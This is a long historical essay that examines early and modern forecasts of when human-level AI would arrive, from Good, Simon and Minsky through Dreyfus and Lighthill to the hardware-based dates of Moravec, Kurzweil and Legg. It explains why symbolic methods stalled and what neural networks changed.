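Good's 1959 forecast, which he called "my own guess," was that a "really useful" machine brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. The guess assumed that somebody would build the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. "Really useful" is vague, but he went on to describe machines that would take over all the problems of science and technology and leave people with no need to work. Nothing of the kind had happened by 1989, the end of his range.

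In 1962 he argued that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the level of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and human forms existed for only about the last million. From there, he thought, a much more expensive machine could match a baby, and a slightly more expensive one could match "the baby Newton". People could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or roughly $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

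Good's argument is about which stage is hardest. He had no estimate of how long the lizard would take, so the argument does not lead to the year 1978. Programs also developed in a different order from the one he expected. They played good checkers, which his lizard could not do, long before any robot could move around as well as a lizard.

Good probably still had 1978 as his best guess when he wrote the 1965 statement that the machine would more probably than not arrive before 2001. The two estimates are consistent, and flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reproduces a note in which Good said that the paper came from talks in October 1962 and January 1963 and that he had a first draft by April 1963. In 1970 he gave a central date sixteen years later than his 1962 one.

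### Simon's twenty years

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is his best-known sentence on general intelligence, and people usually quote it without its context. Muehlhauser points out that it comes from a passage about which jobs people would still have in 1980, and that Simon expected quite a lot of jobs to remain.

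Simon based his answer on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the job at which they are relatively best. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a clerk but digs ditches only twice as fast as a labourer, a firm with only a few such machines will put them on the accounts and pay people to dig. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that requires flexibility in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a procedure, and in services where customers want to meet a person. He thought people would be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

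Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI, but the passage doesn't support that reading very well. Comparative advantage explains how people could still have jobs even if machines could do everything, and Simon introduced the disputed sentence with "technologically" and the next one with "economically". In context, his forecast about employment is much milder than the quotation suggests, but his forecast about what machines could do is just as bold.

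That forecast failed in 1980, and it is still false in December 2026, because there is plenty of ordinary manual work that no machine can do. Simon said he had argued for the technological claim earlier in the text, and he described his study of occupations as "armchair analysis". The occupational forecast did better, since people were still driving the earth-movers in 1980, but this was mainly because no machine could do it, which was not the reason he had given.

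### Minsky's lifetime and generation

In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. No machine had done so when Minsky died in 2016, but his statement can't really be false, because he wrote only that machines "may" surpass us.

Minsky gave some of his reasons at a panel discussion the same year. He said that the IBM 704, a mid-1950s computer, was by then solving problems ten times as difficult as in 1958 or 1959, and that only the programming had changed. He doubted that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he would not rule it out. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) He also bet that, with the right program, the machine could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce,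 who directed research at Bell Laboratories and said he was no expert on computers, asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In 1967 Minsky predicted that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence, he cited machines that played games and learned to play them, that handled abstract mathematical problems, and that dealt with expressions in ordinary language.

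Minsky's own laboratory was also building a robot that could stack blocks. In May 1967, the trade magazine Electronics described its mechanical arm as "rather primitive". The robot measured the brightness of one spot at a time by waiting until enough light came in, which took longer for dark spots, and Minsky was looking forward to a new eye that wouldn't "spend a lot of time looking at a hole". The games and the algebra were real achievements, but the robot already showed that machines were much further behind in some areas of intellect than in others.

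If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and his prediction had not come true by then. The phrase about few compartments remaining fairly describes 2026, so that half of the forecast came true about thirty years late. The other half, "substantially solved", is too vague to date.

### Three to eight years

The most often quoted forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then teach itself, reach genius level in a few months and, a few months after that, have "incalculable" powers. Darrach wrote that he checked this with other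 researchers, and that many thought it "somewhat wishful" and said 15 years instead. No such machine existed by 1978, the latest date in Minsky's forecast, or by 1985, when the other researchers' 15 years ended.

Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gathers the testimony from three books. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, reports that he issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said he had actually agreed with McCarthy that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using that line before 1981, or of McCarthy using his own version ("five to 500 years") before 1977.

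Darrach's article is unreliable. Its subject was Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Darrach misspelled the name throughout. He called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without any message from Earth. According to Crevier, it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also described watching it search several rooms, push a ramp into place, drive up the ramp and nudge a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, a leader of the project, told McCorduck that the laboratory had been changing computers throughout Darrach's time there and had never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

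The quotation is also hard to reconcile with what Minsky wrote the next month. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) told the Pentagon agency that funded them that current programs did very well on puzzles and games but "hardly approach the competence of a small child" when a problem called for some understanding of space, time or people's desires. They printed an impressive conversation between a person and Terry Winograd's program, which moved simulated toy blocks, and twice warned the agency not to read too much into it. In June 1973, a few months before the earliest of the *Life* dates, Minsky and Papert (1973) listed a "Language-Vision-Action Demonstration" as the first milestone in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, a goal far short of the office politics in the quotation.

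But Darrach did not invent everything. He wrote that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just started trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and their proposal does describe a new project on stories for young children. In the same proposal they guessed that a powerful intelligence could find its way around the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements, which suggests they did not expect to wait four hundred years. Minsky also enjoyed shocking people. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993 a former associate begged him to check any outrageous remark, because "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". Minsky may have said something similar to Darrach as a provocation, which Darrach then reported as a forecast.

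The dispute sets the word of a careless reporter against that of Minsky, who had a reputation to protect. A recording would settle it. The rebuttal might at least show which words Minsky objected to, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. The quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's prediction, and his 1967 statement is a better example of his optimism because he published it himself.

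### Shannon, Licklider and the survey of 1972

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal but was more cautious than Minsky or Simon. At the 1961 panel he granted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but it might be very slow, and somebody would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer, in which individual components had no identifiable function and large groups of them did the work together. This describes modern neural networks well, although Shannon was thinking of new hardware and today's networks run as programs on digital chips.

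In 1963 he also wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets "within the next decade or two", and he was right. He expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming in ten or twenty years, a prediction that is harder to judge. He thought the problem of machines that might outsmart people and take over was "a long way in the future" and might never come up.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued in 1960 for a close partnership between people and computers, in which people would set the goals and machines would do the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". His range for the end of the partnership therefore ran from 1975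 to 2465. Licklider was honest about how little anyone knew, but a range that wide is nearly impossible to get wrong, so he deserves less credit for it than Shannon does for his remark on nerve nets.

Both men were individuals, like Good and Minsky, and one can find a quotation for almost any view. The best evidence of what the field as a whole believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the following year. Muehlhauser gives their answers on when computers would show intelligence "at [the] adult human level":

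| Answer | Share of respondents | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. The first two groups were wrong, since no system had the general abilities of an adult at the end of 2022. Only the largest group can still be right. The organisers apparently did not ask how confident people were, so a respondent who ticked "more than 50 years" may have been certain or guessing.

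Michie's survey can't quite show that Simon and Minsky never spoke for their colleagues, because it came twelve years after Simon's prediction and five years after Minsky's, when the field had already met some serious disappointments. But other evidence suggests that the published dates came from unusual people. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers do not mention how long human-level AI would take. Of 65 individual forecasts in a collection he examined, only five came from the first AI scientists before 1971. Armstrong and colleagues also cite the survey as a hint, from a single data point, that experts who choose to publish a date differ from the rest of their field.

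### How exaggerated the hype is

Muehlhauser's verdict applies to the *Life* quotation, which would be the most extreme forecast of the period if it were genuine. It also applies to the Dartmouth proposal, which people often credit with promising to solve intelligence in one summer. It does not apply to Simon's twenty-year forecast, where the neglected context is about jobs. Nobody needs to exaggerate Good's date of 1978 or Minsky's forecast of a single generation, because both men wrote plainly and were wrong by decades.

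It is unclear how optimistic McCarthy was in 1963. Hans Moravec, his former student, wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project that year with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. If so, McCarthy was as optimistic as anyone, and his 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" was a large change of mind. But Moravec was writing 25 years later, and Muehlhauser cites nothing McCarthy wrote at the time that states the ten-year goal.

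## Why early successes did not carry over to harder problems

The people who predicted general machine intelligence had programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, so it seemed that the same methods would achieve general intelligence with more rules and faster computers. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, blamed some of the failed predictions on this inference. He wrote that researchers occasionally devised a general scheme that seemed able to handle any problem once somebody supplied the facts, and then published predicted dates that depended on the scheme being right.

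One of his examples was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in the late 1950s. It compared its current state with its goal, chose an action that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until it reached the goal. It could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river without anyone being eaten.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program led to a similar forecast. The program proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and one reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed its proof for 2,000 years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found the proof credited to Pappus, around AD 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but machines were not doing so in 1963.

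### Search

In a combinatorial explosion, b choices at each of d steps produce bᵈ possible sequences. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players. That makes 35⁸⁰ sequences, or roughly 10¹²³. A computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 10¹⁰⁷ years.

A program can stop searching long before the end of the game, but the number of sequences it must examine still grows just as fast with each move it looks ahead. In three minutes, this computer could examine every sequence of seven moves, but not every sequence of eight. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences by 35, so the computer would need to be 35 times as fast, which is slightly more than five doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, that would take about ten years.

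Alpha-beta pruning is one way to shrink the search without changing its result. Once a program has found a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move. At best, this doubles the depth the program can search in the same time, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

By the same arithmetic, success at checkers was little evidence that a program would succeed at chess. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took 7 as a plausible number of legal moves at each turn in checkers and 30 in chess. On those figures, a computer fast enough to look six moves ahead in chess can look ten ahead in checkers.

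Considering fewer moves helps far more than computing faster. A rule of thumb that left five plausible moves out of 35 would let the billion-a-second computer look sixteen moves ahead instead of seven. But the rule will sometimes discard the best move, and a rule for choosing chess moves is useless for proving theorems or reading a sentence. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, found that programs worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about each problem. His *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) singled out failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

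McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He was right about the history, but he also admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the field in Lighthill (1973), the volume that printed the survey with replies, but conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics. Researchers therefore had to write new heuristics by hand for each new subject.

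### A world of toy blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finished a program called SHRDLU that seemed to avoid this problem. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks on a simulated table. SHRDLU carried out possible commands, queried impossible or ambiguous ones, and answered questions about what was or had been on the table.

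The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid on the block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto the block that is already in the box. SHRDLU could tell which was meant by checking its list of where everything was.

That method depended on a tabletop world with few objects, which the program could describe completely and correctly, and where nothing happened unless the user ordered it. Lighthill admired the work, but pointed out that a large computer was only just sufficient for a slow conversation about this tiny world. He also argued that the combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any attempt to extend it. Sutherland thought this last claim was almost an act of faith, since nobody could know how much improved heuristics would help.

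SHRDLU never grew into a general system. Winograd had defined each word by what it meant for blocks, so "pick up" meant lifting one. People also pick up a friend from the station, a cold or some Spanish, and facts about blocks don't help a program interpret these uses. Each new subject needed its own definitions, and outside a simulation nobody can supply a complete list of the facts. Winograd eventually gave up the approach.

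### Translation and common sense

Machine translation researchers had no closed world to work in. According to Dreyfus, they had a working mechanical dictionary in 1954, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the subject over the next ten years. The dictionary could replace words one at a time but could not choose between two meanings of a word.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained the difficulty in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A reader knows that "pen" must mean an enclosure, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. That fact isn't in any grammar book, and a translator needs countless others like it. Bar-Hillel also explained that researchers had been optimistic because they had solved many problems quickly and felt nearly finished, though the problems they had solved were the easy ones.

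In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported to the US government that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in immediate prospect. That modest forecast held for decades. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to Muehlhauser, who takes this from a standard textbook.

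Programs seemed to fail because they lacked everyday knowledge, so a small group of researchers tried to write that knowledge down in formal logic. Drew McDermott had promoted the idea in papers and a textbook, but he later reported "with special pain" that his conclusions about its progress were mostly negative (McDermott, 1987).

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, was the largest attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge. Its staff typed in facts such as that people who have died stay dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest mainly by reading. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years, and people were still entering knowledge by hand. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it missed its main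 target, and his estimate of its size was too low by a factor of about a hundred. One reason is that everyday rules have exceptions (birds fly, but not penguins or birds in a freezer), and the exceptions have exceptions too.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now called Moravec's paradox, but Lighthill had already reported the evidence for it in his survey. He found researchers all over the world disenchanted with robots that combined a camera and a hand. Telling everyday objects apart took large amounts of computer time, even against a clean background, and the coordination that an octopus can learn had proved very difficult to reproduce.

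Lighthill also mentioned an automatic system, built by ordinary control engineering, that landed airliners more safely than pilots did. McCarthy replied that this system only had to follow radio signals to a straight runway that somebody had already cleared. Landing on a dirt strip would need artificial intelligence, he said, because the system would have to find the strip visually and check it for cows and potholes.

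Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels hard, though it may not be. I. J. Good had made a similar guess, that most of the difficulty lay in building the mind of a small lizard.

How long ago a skill evolved can't be the whole explanation, though. Language is much younger than vision, yet computers played excellent chess long before they could hold a conversation. Whether people can state the rules of a skill may matter more, since the rules of chess fit on a page but nobody can write down how to recognise a cup.

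### Programs called UNDERSTAND

Researchers also misled themselves with names. McDermott, an insider, thought the field was always on the border of "crackpottery". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he complained about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" (quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). A programmer who does this assumes what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

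The name "General Problem Solver" can lead to the same mistake. Someone who hears that the General Problem Solver has solved a river-crossing puzzle may expect it to go on to solve other kinds of problems. If the program were called G0034, they would learn only that it had solved the puzzle.

McDermott also criticized researchers who list the faults of a program's first version and treat the list as if it were the second version. This was the criticism Ireson-Paine enjoyed most, as he wrote in a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. McCarthy made the related complaint that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked, so nobody could tell what else the method was good for.

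### Dreyfus's forecast

Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early attack on the field. According to Brey (2001), RAND, where his brother Stuart worked, hired him as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus concluded that they were on completely the wrong track.

Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that no digital program could. First, they use cues at the edge of attention. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, because these cues make that part of the board look interesting. Only then does the player start counting out moves. Second, people see which features of a problem are essential before they try anything. Third, they can leave a word vague until the situation calls for precision. Dreyfus thought a digital computer couldn't do this because it needs definite values. The meaning of each word depends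 on the others, so the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any.

He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said which of them digital computers could manage.

| Activity | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1965 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by repetition, whatever the context | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Right |
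| Exact rules, few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Right |
| Exact rules, too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong; computers beat the best players |
| No explicit rules, meaning depends on context | Riddles, translation, distorted patterns | Impossible on a digital computer | Wrong; neural networks do all three |

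Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near". He compared the field to alchemy, and its progress to a man climbing a tree and reporting that he is getting closer to the moon. He thought real progress would need an entirely different kind of machine, and that until then people should work in partnership with computers.

Papert replied with equal rudeness. Dreyfus had claimed that a machine betting on horses would sometimes lose to a person because it must leave out some relevant fact, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. Papert pointed out that people leave out facts too. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. His best argument was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

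Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against the MIT program MacHack, which beat him soundly. A newsletter printed the game under Dreyfus's statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the statement, but his claim about the boundary was a prediction, so the same defense doesn't apply to it.

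*AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of one chapter of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, calls Dreyfus's analysis astoundingly prescient for 1965. He expected the optimism of the day to fade, and he identified ambiguity and context as the reasons. He was an outsider with no training in the subject, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that by all reasonable measures he should have been a worse guide than the Dartmouth group. Dreyfus predicted which tasks computers would manage and which would stay hard, and for about thirty years he was mostly right. Because he made both kinds of prediction, he is not open to the objection, raised by a reader of the blog post, that someone who always answers "never" will look wise for a while and has nothing to teach.

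He wrongly inferred that if nobody can write down the rules for a task, no digital computer can do it. He was right about programs built from hand-written rules, which were nearly all the programs he had seen, but digital computers went on to do most of what he had said they could not.

### The Lighthill report

Lighthill had no background in artificial intelligence and spent two months on his survey. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, and thought both had made respectable if disappointing progress. He criticized the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which included chess programs and SHRDLU. He saw no good reason for it except to help the other two, and he thought it was failing to do so.

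Some scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He agreed with those who thought general learning systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and he was right. He also expected the field to split up over the next 25 years, and people who knew a particular application in detail to get the best results. This describes the 1980s and 1990s fairly well, although the field kept its name. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so later progress doesn't prove him wrong. But he also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

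The replies were mostly about what the field was for. McCarthy said Lighthill's categories left out the field's main activity, studying problem solving in general, whether by people or machines. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He added that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill.

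Lighthill's critics forecast no better than he did. Sutherland thought that progress on general heuristics was speeding up. McCarthy said he would lose a £250 bet with David Levy, a Scottish chess master, if chess programs were still no better than experienced amateurs in 1978. Levy beat the best program that year and collected. According to a textbook Muehlhauser cites, the British government used Lighthill's report to end its support for the research in all but two universities.

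### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The next wave of optimism centered on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules to one narrow subject. This approach was consistent with Lighthill's advice. R1, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was saving about $10 million a year. Muehlhauser found that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial products like these, with little talk of human-level machines.

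Narrow programs therefore proved useful, as promised, though less widely than investors hoped. The systems had no common sense for handling cases their rules did not cover, and large rule sets were expensive to keep up to date.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers based on logical inference that could, among other things, converse and translate. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, where Cyc began. The Japanese project wound down in the early 1990s. It had produced fast parallel computers for running logic programs, but they could not converse or translate as planned, and ordinary computers soon outperformed them.

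### What neural networks changed

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later described a second school of research that had existed alongside the symbolic one from the start. It modelled neurons instead of symbols, and took learning instead of problem solving as its example of intelligence. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published proofs that very simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for all neural networks shrank to almost nothing. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, so treating them as a case against all neural networks was the same mistake Papert had accused Hubert Dreyfus of making.

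Training networks on large amounts of data overcame several obstacles, because the networks learn knowledge programmers had been unable to write down. In the 1960s, programmers had to choose the features a program used to recognise a picture. A modern network learns its own features, typically starting with edges and building up to whole objects.

A network can learn which moves are worth searching. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead without such guidance is impractical. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor AlphaZero examined tens of thousands of chess positions a second, while the conventional program it defeated examined tens of millions. These programs run on digital computers and do something close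 to what Dreyfus said people do, first noticing the interesting part of the board and then counting out moves.

Language models also avoid the circle that Dreyfus thought would trap a digital computer. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers. At first, "pen" gets the same list in every sentence. Each layer of the network then adjusts every word's list using the lists for the words around it. The lists for "toy", "box" and "in" shift the list for "pen" towards the meaning "enclosure", while the list for "pen" also changes theirs, so no word's meaning has to be settled first. The network also learned something equivalent to the relative sizes of boxes and pens, without anyone typing them in, because it helped to predict text.

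All this took vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1965, which was Papert's point about size. It also took billions of pages of writing and pictures, and there is no comparable supply of data for training robots. People have put their words and photographs online for decades, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingertips while folding a shirt. A real robot arm can practise only in real time, and it breaks things. Simulated practice is faster, but simulations model friction and soft materials poorly.

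Robotics has still improved a great deal. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and legged robots can cross rough ground. But as of December 2026, no robot can enter an unfamiliar house and cook, clean and do the laundry as reliably as a person. This is partly because errors accumulate over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 99 times in 100 will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, so it must also detect and correct its mistakes.

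## Dates drawn from the growth of computing power

The founders guessed their dates from what early programs could do. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A small group of futurists kept predicting dates, but based them on hardware. They estimated how much computing the brain does, tracked how much computing a dollar buys, and extended that trend until it matched their estimate for the brain.

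The whole method fits on one line:

date = today + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ present machine)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the brain's computing power and that of today's machine. If the brain is 1,000 times as powerful, about ten doublings will close the gap, which takes twenty years at two years each. If the estimate of the brain's power is ten times too low, the date is later by only 3.3 doublings, or about seven years. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

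### Two estimates of the brain

Moravec began with the retina because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second for the whole brain.

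The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec later described how his estimate had grown. In the early 1970s he counted switching operations and got 10¹². In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

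Moravec also checked the estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so to match Deep Blue at chess it would have to run about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

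In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. This is closer to the computing power needed to simulate the brain's wiring, whereas Moravec estimated what an efficient program would need to do the same job as the brain. Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but thought it enough for a program that imitated the combined effect of a thousand neurons.

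The two estimates differ by a factor of 200, or about 7.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, that takes 11.5 years. The table applies the formula starting in 1998, when, according to Moravec, a typical AI program ran on a computer that executed 500 million instructions a second.

| Doubling time | Date for 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | Date for 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) |
|---|---|---|
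| One year | 2016 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2036 |
| Two years | 2033 | 2048 |

Changing the doubling time from one year to two makes the predicted date 17 years later in one column and 25 years later in the other. Both shifts are larger than the difference caused by disagreement about the brain's computing power.

### What dates they drew

In 1974 Moravec proposed wiring together a million of Intel's new microprocessors. He thought this would take about ten years and a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the decade he expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about twenty years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories worked on theirs. By the mid-1980s he no longer assumed a special effort and predicted that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough by 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate of the brain's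 computing power tenfold and lowered the computer's price to $1,000, but the date hardly changed because computing prices had fallen faster in the 1990s.

The price matters because Moravec thought nobody would spend twenty million dollars on an artificial person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He also allowed time for software, predicting in *Rise of the Robots* that machines of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became cheap.

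Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain was 200 times Moravec's, yet he gave a similar date for the hardware. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, he said that a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about twenty years. His date was that early because he assumed that computing power was doubling every year and that the doubling time was getting shorter. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

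Vinge based his 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He gave a range of 2005 to 2030, but did not calculate it from the size of the brain.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has kept almost the same date for human-level AI for well over a decade. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post (Al Fin, 2009), gives his estimate as 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 Legg wrote that his prediction was unchanged, with a most likely year of 2025 and an average of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. A curve of the shape he specified reaches a 50 per cent chance in about 2027.

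Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed this view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He accepted that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and he added a step that Moravec's calculation lacks. Cheap computing and plentiful data would make algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable, so people would probably look for them and find them. He expected that in the 2020s it would be possible to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that big things would then start happening.

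Legg also said he would judge success in two stages. A machine would first have to pass a broad set of tests of what people can typically do. A team would then search for ordinary mental tasks at which it still failed, and if the team found none, he would accept that the machine had probably succeeded. He now calls this level "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

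In September 2026, Legg was still "comfortable" with even odds of AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that it had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

### Did the hardware follow the curve?

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second before 2030, and he was right about speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in 2025, performs roughly 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The card alone cost $1,999 at launch, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. It reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical streams, such as finding edges in an image or running a neural network.

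Moravec was wrong about memory. He estimated that the brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and argued that computers would keep pace because their memory and speed had always grown together. The same card has 32,000 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of what he thought necessary. This shortfall matters in practice because the largest language models don't fit on a home computer.

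The date Kurzweil gave for $1,000 hardware to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second has passed, and his prediction was false. The RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of about 200 in ordinary arithmetic, and by a factor of about six on Nvidia's figure for four-bit arithmetic, the least precise kind the card supports.

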